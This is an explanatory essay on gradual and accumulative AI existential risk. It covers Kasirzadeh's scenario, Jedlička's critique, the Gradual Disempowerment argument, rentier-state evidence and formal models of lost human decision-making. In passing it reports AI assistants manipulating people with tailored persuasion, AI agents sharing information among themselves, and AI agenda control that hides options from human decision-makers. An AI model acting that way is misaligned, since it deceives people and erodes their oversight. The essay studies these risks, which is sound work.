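Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after five harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

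In this scenario, AI assistants manipulate people by learning how each person responds and adjusting their persuasion to match. Someone who has fallen for one false story becomes easier to mislead again. Fabricated material becomes common enough to make rational public debate almost impossible, so people would struggle even to agree that an emergency was happening.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, criminals hack household devices such as refrigerators and smart mirrors, first to steal identities and later to build networks of hijacked devices that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document or a message from a friend is real or synthetic.

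Surveillance spreads through democracies as well as authoritarian states. Citizens resist it, governments respond by watching them more closely, and democratic institutions weaken. Many people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Rights infringement overlaps heavily with surveillance, since Kasirzadeh's main examples of infringement are lost privacy, stifled speech and discriminatory profiling.

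In the scenario, automation has also eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, with separate technology and competing digital currencies. Households would have less to fall back on in a crisis, and the blocs would have less reason to help each other.

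Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. North America and Europe had major blackouts in 2003 and recovered, but this time the earlier harms have left societies much less able to recover. Fragile markets crash. Riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and their divisions make it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems grow worse in the unfamiliar conditions and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

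### Collapse without a machine that wants power

Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require any AI system to have a goal of its own. It ends with nobody in control, unlike Christiano's Part II, where influence-seeking systems are in control after the crisis.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents as a general reason why smaller harms can add up to collapse. The theory holds that small failures can combine into a disaster in a complex, tightly coupled system, even when each part appears to work as intended.

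The scenario needs people with harmful aims, including criminals, propagandists and governments that spy on their citizens. Intent alignment would not stop them, because the AI would be doing what its operator wanted. A halt in AI progress would not be enough either. Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that accumulative risk comes from using AI widely without suitable safeguards. It could therefore keep growing even if technical limits prevented anyone from building a superintelligence.

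### How a survivable shock becomes fatal

A toy calculation shows how this could happen even if the shocks don't change. Suppose a society suffers one shock a year. It recovers fully from any shock smaller than its capacity, but a larger one destroys it. Shocks average 10 in size, and the chance that one exceeds a given size C is e^(−C/10), so large shocks are rare. Capacity starts at 100, and the side effects of AI reduce it by 2 a year.

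| Year | Capacity | Chance that the year's shock is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10 | 80 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 in 400 |
| 30 | 40 | 1 in 55 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 in 7 |

A shock of size 50 would use up half the society's capacity in year 0, but by year 30 it would make the society collapse. The chance of collapse is about 1 per cent over the first 20 years, 8 per cent over the first 30 and 47 per cent over the first 40. People would have little warning, because most such societies would have recovered from 30 shocks in a row by year 30.

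Vredenburgh describes the same problem in banking, her model case of accumulative risk. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve. Until reserves fell below a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not prompt stricter rules. Regulators who judge AI systems one at a time could make a similar mistake, because each new use adds so little risk that caution seems unnecessary, even if all the uses together are dangerous. Vredenburgh therefore favours something like the stress tests that central banks adopted after the financial crisis, which estimate how well a bank would withstand a sudden shock. She adds that researchers still have to work out how to measure the vulnerability of whole societies.

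The calculation's result depends on the assumption that capacity keeps falling. Kasirzadeh gives reasons why it might, but she doesn't measure it, and she leaves finding the critical thresholds to later research. AI could also increase capacity, for example by finding flaws in power-grid software before attackers do. Capacity falls overall only if the harms in the scenario outweigh such gains.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can rebuild after a fatal shock. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and most of the disruption from COVID-19 was temporary.

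Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own explanation, including the failure to recover. That failure needs explaining because people live in many places and circumstances, and a recovery would not have to restore today's institutions. By this standard, the MISTER scenario makes a better case for a global disaster than for an existential one. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulating harms are catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

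### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that people in such scenarios hardly fight back. He criticizes both Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that institutions that no longer depend on people may stop serving them. Jedlička says both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that counteracts it.

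One thing he finds missing is how people interpret events. People act on what they believe is happening, right or wrong. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers may turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused.

Beliefs can also lead to organized protest. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička thinks later protests could be stronger, because many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. He imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals",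 whom it has displaced.

He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems might soften the effect of job losses, while the Chinese government could restrict AI directly. The harms could therefore develop differently in each region.

Jedlička combines these ideas in what he calls a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as the start of runaway self-improvement, that transforms society. A social singularity is a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting that threshold, whether or not it ever arrives. The reaction must be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI; ordinary protest and slow regulation don't qualify. For example, voters who became convinced that superintelligence was two years away might elect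 governments that closed the largest data centres. The prediction would then have prevented the event it described, unlike in a bank run, where it causes the event.

Jedlička doesn't claim that such a break would make people safe. The authorities might suppress an uprising and strengthen the existing order for decades, or people might ignore the warnings and the technological singularity might follow anyway.

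### What the scenarios' authors could answer

Both papers came out before Jedlička's critique, so any reply has to be inferred from them. Kasirzadeh could say that Jedlička overlooks some of what she wrote. Her diagram of accumulating risk is a zigzag because she allows for local recoveries, and she mentions negative feedback that might at first contain the damage. Her scenario also includes resistance to surveillance and a world divided into rival blocs, but the resistance only leads to more surveillance, and both blocs suffer the same collapse. Jedlička overstates his case by saying that the feedback is exclusively harmful, but he is right that nothing people do in the scenario prevents the disaster.

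She could also reply that conflict won't necessarily correct the decline. An uprising against AI companies, or a war over AI, could be the shock that a weakened society fails to survive, and Jedlička expects that some of these conflicts may be violent. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to a smooth decline than to a collapse, and Kasirzadeh's scenario already ends in riots and war. Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist disruptive machines, but they don't settle whether resistance works, because he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

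Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI may weaken protest. They write that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect. Jedlička notes this argument but thinks it gives too little attention to conflict. Kulveit and colleagues could also question how much uneven adoption would help. They warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

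The chance of collapse then depends heavily on how early people respond. In the calculation above, if they stop the decline in year 10 and hold capacity at 80, the chance of collapse over the next 40 years is about 1.3 per cent. If they wait until year 30 and hold capacity at 40, it is about 52 per cent. A social singularity might bring an early response, because people need only expect a danger, not have already suffered from it. But Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and by then much less capacity might be left to protect.

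## Kulveit and co-authors: institutions that stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes economies, cultures and states that keep running, and may even grow faster than ever, but slowly stop serving people because they no longer depend on them. In their account, this requires neither a collapse nor an AI system that seeks power. The six authors presented a revised version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It is a position paper, so its case rests on proposed mechanisms and comparisons with history instead of an experiment.

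### The argument in six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
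4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies use their money to shape the law.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and they may not survive.

Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting out a government, no longer buying from a company or cancelling a newspaper subscription. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. A king who cares only about conquest still needs farmers, soldiers and toolmakers, so he has a selfish reason to prevent famine and to avoid taxing villages until they revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think people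 rarely notice implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

Explicit control partly depends on implicit alignment. A customer can punish a company only if she has money to spend elsewhere, and most people get their money from wages. An election removes a president only if clerks, police officers and soldiers act on the result. Votes and purchases could therefore become ineffective even if people kept the right to vote and shop.

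Human staff also soften the bad incentives that institutions already have. A casino profits from people who can't stop gambling. A manager may feel uneasy about sending a free hotel voucher to a customer who is losing their family's savings, and an employee may tell a journalist about it. Software that chooses who gets the vouchers will do neither unless someone builds it to.

The argument does not depend on institutions serving people well today. In its profile of the problem, the careers organization 80,000 Hours argues more modestly that the systems that produce wars and pollution have also, on balance, let humanity grow in number, get richer and live longer.

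Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, or absolute, where they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The difference matters for each of the three systems in the argument, because the evidence for relative disempowerment is often much better.

### The economy

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how much companies now need people. A company has to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and make things that people want to buy.

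If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, companies would have little reason to pay wages, and most households would lose the income they spend. Earlier machines replaced some skills and made others more valuable, so displaced workers could often move to new jobs. A technology that competes with human thinking in general might take the new jobs too.

Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI, much as it does in Critch's story. AI is also far easier to expand than a human workforce. A hospital can copy a program in minutes, while a new radiologist needs many years of training. Regulation adds to AI's advantage, because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes mostly don't apply to software.

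80,000 Hours describes how control could pass to AI systems as they take over people's work. The first firms and politicians to adopt AI gain power from it. A bank's AI trades better than human traders, or an AI adviser helps a candidate win, and rivals copy them. Years later, a corporate board still has the legal right to overrule its AI, but when it tries, the share price falls because the AI had the better business strategy.

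Companies, governments and individuals might also spend less on human skills before AI can replace them, because they expect that it will. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a course costs a student $100,000 in fees and lost wages, and adds $10,000 a year to later earnings. Over a 40-year career, it would bring in $400,000. If the student expects AI to take over the job after eight years, the expected return falls to $80,000, so they would be better off skipping the course.

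The student makes this choice because of a forecast, while people still do the job better than any machine. If enough students do the same, employers run short of trained people and have another reason to buy AI, so the forecast comes true partly because people believed it. A shortage would also raise wages and draw some students back, which could slow or stop the spiral. Higher wages would help less if the colleges had already closed.

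Relative disempowerment in the economy could look like success. Suppose consumer spending fell from 70 to 7 per cent of output while output grew twentyfold. People would consume twice as much as before, but 93 per cent of output would go to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues imagine most activity going into vast computing infrastructure and calculations that no person understands, for goals that don't matter to anyone. GDP would grow strongly throughout. Under absolute disempowerment, people would earn too little to compete for the land, energy and materials they need to live.

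This picture needs an explanation of who owns the new wealth. If people own the machines, the income goes to people, though perhaps to very few. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, makes this objection and concludes that the economic argument points to extreme inequality among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Even then, people who own no capital lose the influence they had from being useful.

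### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, art, customs and relationships. These change by a process somewhat like natural selection, in which people come up with variations, pass some on and forget the rest. Nobody chooses the overall result, but culture has always needed living people, which has limited how it could change.

Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to lose followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. Communities that refuse to farm or trade also lose out to ones that do. This selection is crude enough that slavery and religious war lasted for centuries, but it has kept every lasting culture compatible with people staying alive and doing useful work.

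Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit as it takes over each step of the process. AI can create new stories, songs and political slogans far faster than people can. Recommendation systems already select much of what people see. If AI systems also become a large part of the audience, an idea could spread and develop among machines without any person holding it. OpenAI's agents did something like this on a small scale during the Hugging Face incident, when they shared information with each other.

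A culture that no longer depends on human hosts could spread even if it harms its human members. Suppose a movement teaches its followers to give their savings to an AI-run organization and have no children. Without AI, the movement would stop publishing when its last followers died. The AI-run organization could keep publishing and recruiting, and could test thousands of versions of its message to find the most persuasive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that culture would lose an important constraint, but expects people with money to keep rejecting ideas that plainly harm them.

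This reply is strongest for harms that people can recognize. A person can see that a friend who joined the movement has become poor and lonely. A general change in taste is harder to notice, because people judge the new culture by standards it helped form. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make entertainment more addictive, until the same methods can influence elections.

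In relative cultural disempowerment, people would still enjoy books, friends and festivals, but AI systems would produce most of the culture and increasingly decide how it develops. In the absolute form, culture would harm people directly, and they would no longer have the shared ideas or relationships they need to resist it. For example, someone who spends every evening with an AI companion might be content but have nobody to turn to for help if the government cut off their electricity.

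The argument has the least evidence for its claims about culture. The loss of the old limit makes harmful ideas easier to sustain, but that doesn't mean they would win. AI could equally help people preserve small languages or find others who share their interests. Whether culture would turn against people depends on who pays for the AI systems and what they reward, which is a question about the economy.

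### The state

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. A government that depends on taxes from wages and trade has a reason to protect property, educate workers and keep them healthy. It may also have to bargain with taxpayers, who can evade taxes, emigrate or demand a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

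Rulers also depend on soldiers and police officers to use force for them, and some refuse when ordered to shoot their neighbours. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. A government with automated surveillance and armed machines would not face that danger, because protesters couldn't win over the machines sent to disperse them.

Ordinary officials also limit the state, because a government can carry out only the policies that its staff can think of, understand and agree to put into practice. A tax inspector may show mercy to a bankrupt farmer, and a clerk may delay an order that seems cruel. This discretion also produces corruption and waste, so reformers would have good reasons to replace officials with AI, but doing so would remove some protection against abuse.

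People could then live under laws they are unable to understand. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Legislators would keep their formal powers, but AI would do much of the work of carrying out the law. Officials might come to see human decision-making as inefficient or even a security risk. A citizen who wanted to challenge a benefits decision might need one AI to explain it and another to argue the appeal before an automated court.

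In the relative form of disempowerment, people would keep public services, elections and most of their rights, but policy would respond less and less to what they wanted. In the absolute form, they could not rely on the state for safety or freedom, and might have no way to stop it from taking what they had. The absolute form is a large step beyond the relative one, because a government that no longer needs people may still have no reason to hurt them.

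### How a repair in one system can weaken another

People who see trouble in one system can try to use the others to fix it. If wages collapse, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues use this remedy as their example of mutual reinforcement, because it restores people's incomes but makes them dependent on a state that needs them less than before.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 in tax. If bad government causes the worker to emigrate or die early, the treasury loses $15,000 a year. Now suppose AI companies pay all the taxes and the state gives the same person $20,000 a year. If that person emigrates or dies, the treasury saves $20,000 a year. Public services change the exact sums, but the state now spends money on each citizen instead of making money from them.

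Citizens also lose bargaining power. Workers who dislike a policy can strike and cost the government revenue. People who live on government payments have no work to withhold, and the government can threaten to cut those payments. They can still vote, so the outcome depends on whether explicit control can survive without implicit alignment.

The example of pensioners suggests that it sometimes can. Most retired people do no paid work and receive money from the state, yet governments in democracies are usually afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. But workers also support pensions, because they would otherwise have to support their retired parents and because nearly all of them expect to retire. If nobody's work were needed at any age, that support would disappear, so pensions are weak evidence of what would happen then.

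The systems can weaken one another in other ways. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby against limits on AI and fund entertainment and news that make human oversight seem old-fashioned. Voters who accept this view will elect governments that remove more oversight. A country that tried to protect jobs by law would therefore face pressure from its companies and perhaps from its voters.

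The same connections can also let one system correct problems in another. Workers who lost income in earlier industrial changes used elections to win labour laws, and newspapers exposed companies that endangered the public. Links between systems therefore don't make decline likely by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that AI weakens several systems at about the same time, leaving none strong enough to repair the others. This is plausible if the same technology replaces workers, officials and writers, but a country that automated its factories long before its government would have more time to respond.

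### How far the comparison with oil states carries

The main historical precedent for a state that doesn't need its people is the rentier state. It gets most of its income from rents, which come from controlling something valuable, such as an oil field, and little from taxing its citizens' work. According to the usual theory, oil lets a ruler keep taxes low and reward supporters, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less power to get it. One result is that oil wealth tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, which political scientists call the resource curse. If AI profits worked like oil revenue, they might have the same effect everywhere.

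Researchers disagree about whether the curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect. A country with weak institutions may rely on oil because it failed to build other industries, and it may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't separate these causes. They therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between countries. They found no general tendency for resources to block democracy.

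Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found no strong evidence of a curse until the 1970s. From about 1980, however, oil wealth strongly reduced the chance that an authoritarian country would become democratic. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as those with it. When only larger producers were counted as oil countries, the rest did so five times as often.

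Most of the long record contains little information about oil. No country produced $100 worth of it per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Andersen and Ross also fault an inference that Haber and Menaldo drew from 53 countries that relied on resources. Most of these countries became more democratic over time, and Haber and Menaldo counted that as evidence against the curse without checking how much countries without oil had changed. Those countries became more democratic by a wider margin.

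Andersen and Ross's explanation for the change matters more for AI than the averages. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the industry or forced better contracts, and rulers began to receive the money. Oil appears to have protected authoritarian governments only once they received the income.

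This pattern supports Kulveit and colleagues' idea that a state's source of income affects how it treats its citizens. It also suggests that, in their redistribution example, a society would have to choose which of two dangers to manage. If AI companies keep their profits, a government that has lost its income from wages may become poor and weak while the companies become powerful. If the government taxes those profits heavily enough to support everyone, it comes to resemble the oil states after nationalization.

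Researchers still dispute the political effects of oil, and Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that they may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. *PoliSciData's Correcting the Resource Curse* reports research on the Arabian Peninsula which suggests that survivorship bias may produce false evidence of a resource curse. This would happen if small monarchies with oil tended to survive as independent states while their neighbours absorbed the ones without it. There would then be many oil-rich monarchies today even if oil had never helped a monarch stay in power.

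Guyana is a recent test, because it already had competitive elections when it discovered enormous oil reserves. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicted, and describe the result as "politics with resources". One country over a few years can't settle whether the theory is right, especially since oil money may take decades to change a state.

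Guyana also points to a gap in the comparison. Andersen and Ross's finding is about authoritarian countries that fail to become democratic, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues also requires existing democracies to stop serving their citizens. Canada and the United States produced significant amounts of oil throughout the period and remained democracies, as did Norway after its discoveries. Venezuela had decades of elected government before it became authoritarian, so oil doesn't guarantee stability either. Some researchers whom Brooks and Kurtz discuss think resource wealth stabilizes whatever government a country already has. On that view, AI revenue might entrench a democracy as easily as a dictatorship.

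AI could also make a state less dependent on people than oil ever has. Saudi Arabia still needs soldiers, teachers and clerks, and its oil industry needs engineers. A government with capable AI might need none of them. The danger may therefore be greater than it looks from rentier states, but we can't tell from them how much greater, because none of them has become that independent of people.

The evidence from the oil states best fits relative disempowerment. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have little power to remove their rulers, but many of them live very comfortably. Their governments have chosen to share some of the wealth, whether out of loyalty, religion or fear of unrest. These countries are weak evidence that a state will let its citizens starve if it doesn't need them.

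### From lost influence to possible extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived and life never became worse than it is today. In their view, humanity would still lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, and with it most of what the future could have offered. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether such a loss has to be bad. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost much of its relative power through the Industrial Revolution, and people don't generally regard that as a tragedy.

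The comparison shows that a shrinking share of power isn't a catastrophe in itself. But the aristocrats kept the protection of the law, and they lost power to other people, who needed the same air, food and peace that they did. Whether losing power to AI would be as harmless for humanity depends on what replaced human choices, because the same loss of influence could lead to very different futures. 80,000 Hours allows that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia, and contrasts it with a future in which machines without conscious experience compete for resources.

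The argument for extinction is longer. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of influence would be global, so no unaffected society could help, and permanent, so people could not correct it later. People also need a great deal of land, energy and clean water to live well. Systems that did not need people could divert all of these resources without wishing to harm them, as the companies do at the end of Critch's story.

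A simple calculation shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute. Take the economy described earlier, in which consumer spending falls from 70 to 7 per cent of output while output grows twentyfold. Suppose that all buyers, whether households or automated companies, spend a tenth of their budgets on land. Land is divided in proportion to spending, so people's share of it also falls from 70 to 7 per cent. They would have twice as many manufactured goods as they do today, but only a tenth as much land.

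People could respond by bidding more for land. If they spent half their budget on it while other buyers still spent a tenth of theirs, people would keep about 27 per cent of the land. They would have only slightly more of everything else than they have now, even though the economy would be twenty times larger. If their share of spending kept falling, they would eventually have to give up either space or goods they needed.

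However, this calculation treats people as buyers who own no land. People and their governments own nearly all of it, and landowners get richer when automated companies bid up the price. People who kept their property could rent it to those companies and buy food with the proceeds. As Christiano pointed out to Critch, people need only a small part of such a rich economy, so a government could feed everyone cheaply. People would starve only if they sold or lost their property and the state refused to protect or feed them.

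The account tries to explain how both could happen through mutual reinforcement. People without wages might sell their land to pay their bills, a culture shaped by machines might make this seem sensible, and a state funded by taxes on automated companies might side with the buyers. Each step is possible, but the account gives no estimate of how strong these pressures would be compared with people's wish to stay alive. That wish would probably grow much stronger once shortages appeared, and the people running governments and companies would need food too.

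Much therefore depends on whether the loss of influence is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish having little influence from also having no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, dismiss the delegate or take the work back. The existential danger begins only when they lose that power for good. By this standard, if a country's citizens live on state payments but can still elect a new government whose orders are obeyed, they are more vulnerable but not yet permanently disempowered. The oil states can't show how such a country would lose its last means of correction, because each still relies on people to carry out its orders.

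## Models and measurements of lost human influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose influence, but not how fast this would happen or when it would become permanent. Formal models can at least show what the speed and the point of permanence depend on. An economic model examines what happens to the value of human work. Two newer models examine who makes decisions and whether an institution that has handed decisions to AI can take them back.

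### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into very small tasks and order them by complexity. They suggest measuring complexity by the computing power a machine needs for the task. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes far more than adding up a column of figures. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of complexity and only people can do the rest. That level rises steadily as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one lowers the value of the others.

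Let K be the stock of machines, L the number of workers, Φ the share of tasks that machines can do and A general productivity. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

This holds until Φ reaches K/(K + L), after which output stays at A(K + L). The table applies the formula to an economy with nine units of machines, one unit of labour and A = 1. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output.

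| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At first, automation helps workers because plentiful machines do the automated tasks cheaply, and people can concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Later, people crowd into so few tasks that each extra worker adds little to output. When 90 per cent of tasks are automated, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. By then the wage has fallen by more than three quarters from its peak, although output has kept growing.

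Firms would also build more machines during this time, which raises wages as long as some tasks still need people. With four times as many machines, the wage at 80 per cent automation would be 12 instead of 3.2. Wages therefore depend on how fast firms add machines compared with how fast tasks are automated.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse however much people invest. If there is no limit, some work always remains for people, and wages depend on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually collapse if that share shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, and grow forever if it shrinks more slowly.

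Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. When human-only tasks shrink by 1 per cent a year and never run out, output and wages both rise, with output growing at about 2 per cent a year. When machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years end. When machines reach that point in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last case, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, so wages collapse and start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter account of these scenarios, attributes the differences to the complexity of the tasks and the speed of AI progress. After a collapse, wages would be a little over a third of their starting level.

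Two extensions of the model change its results for wages. In the first, production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Automation then eventually outpaces investment, even when some tasks always need people. If the owners of this resource receive a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years, even in the scenario where they otherwise rise forever. In the second, society reserves some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Enough reserved jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

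The model is a proof that wages can collapse while output booms, given competitive markets and a single ordering of tasks by difficulty. It doesn't show that people lose control of the economy, because its one typical household owns all the machines as well as doing all the work, and so gets much richer as its wages collapse. The result supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that companies could stop needing workers, but what happens to people who own no machines depends on politics, which the model leaves out.

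### Who can still settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model decisions directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organization RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whenever they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power when any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

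For example, suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace people on the committee.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
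| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The first replacement leaves people with four of the five seats but removes six of the ten three-person coalitions that could decide without an AI. After the second, the three remaining people can act without AI support only if they all agree. After the third, people can't pass anything without an AI's vote, and the AI members no longer need a human vote.

Moon and Boudreaux call this path AI enfranchisement. Human disenfranchisement is simpler because people drop out of the decision, as when a bank lets software approve loans that a panel used to discuss. AI can also gain power by controlling the agenda. Suppose an AI reads 20 proposals and sends the committee the two it rates highest. People still hold all five seats and all ten coalitions, but they can't choose any of the other 18. In an interview about the work, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*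 (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle path because people wouldn't know what the AI had left out.

In the model, the end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, such as an AI whose recommendation always becomes policy. Identifying the danger also requires knowing who is in the coalition, because a human committee that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition too, made up of all its members.

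Boudreaux says such a state could be hard to reverse because AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complicated and expensive. He and Moon therefore advise organizations to track the membership of decisive coalitions over the years and to test whether they could restore human decision-making. To restore it, organizations would need to keep enough people with the expertise, knowledge of the institution and practice at deliberating to take over. They also suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how each new AI model might affect human decisions.

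The model can describe a loss of influence precisely, but it doesn't show that societies are moving towards the end state. It also assumes that observers can identify who is able to settle a question, which is easy in a committee with written rules but hard in a market or a culture.

Having a vote is also different from getting what one wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, passengers on an automated train can be in control of their journey without controlling the train. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If faulty software disrupts the food supply, for example, a government may keep its full say in decisions and still be unable to feed its citizens. The paper treats control as a matter of degree, so people can lose it over minor goals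 while keeping it over more important ones.

### When rebuilding stops paying

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain why an institution might never take back the decisions it has delegated to AI. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect dangers that build up slowly. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news to hold people's attention worsen this myopia. Agencies move staff from prevention to emergencies, and experts in long-term risks leave. The agencies then delegate more decisions to AI, and their remaining staff get even less practice at making them.

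Once an institution has lost enough human skill, rebuilding that skill is no longer worth the cost. Suppose a ministry would gain $20 million over ten years from having its own forecasters. While a few experienced people remain to train recruits, rebuilding the team costs $10 million and is worthwhile. If the cost rises to $30 million after they leave, a ministry that weighs costs against benefits will keep relying on AI.

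Sahoo represents an institution's capacity to question and change AI decisions as C, which changes each year according to

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U).

D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, and U is 1 if its skills go unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates half its decisions and doesn't use its skills loses 13 per cent of its capacity each year and has about 12 per cent left after 15 years. Sahoo reports that institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years with other rates of loss. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions only delay this.

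However, the equation has no term for training new people. Capacity can stay the same or fall but can never grow, so any lasting delegation eventually reduces it to almost nothing. Trying different rates of loss changes when this happens but can't test whether the decline is inevitable. If the institution in the example also restored 5 per cent of its original capacity every year, its capacity would level off at about 38 per cent of the original. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a package of reforms that includes protected budgets for prevention, but the equation as written can't produce a recovery.

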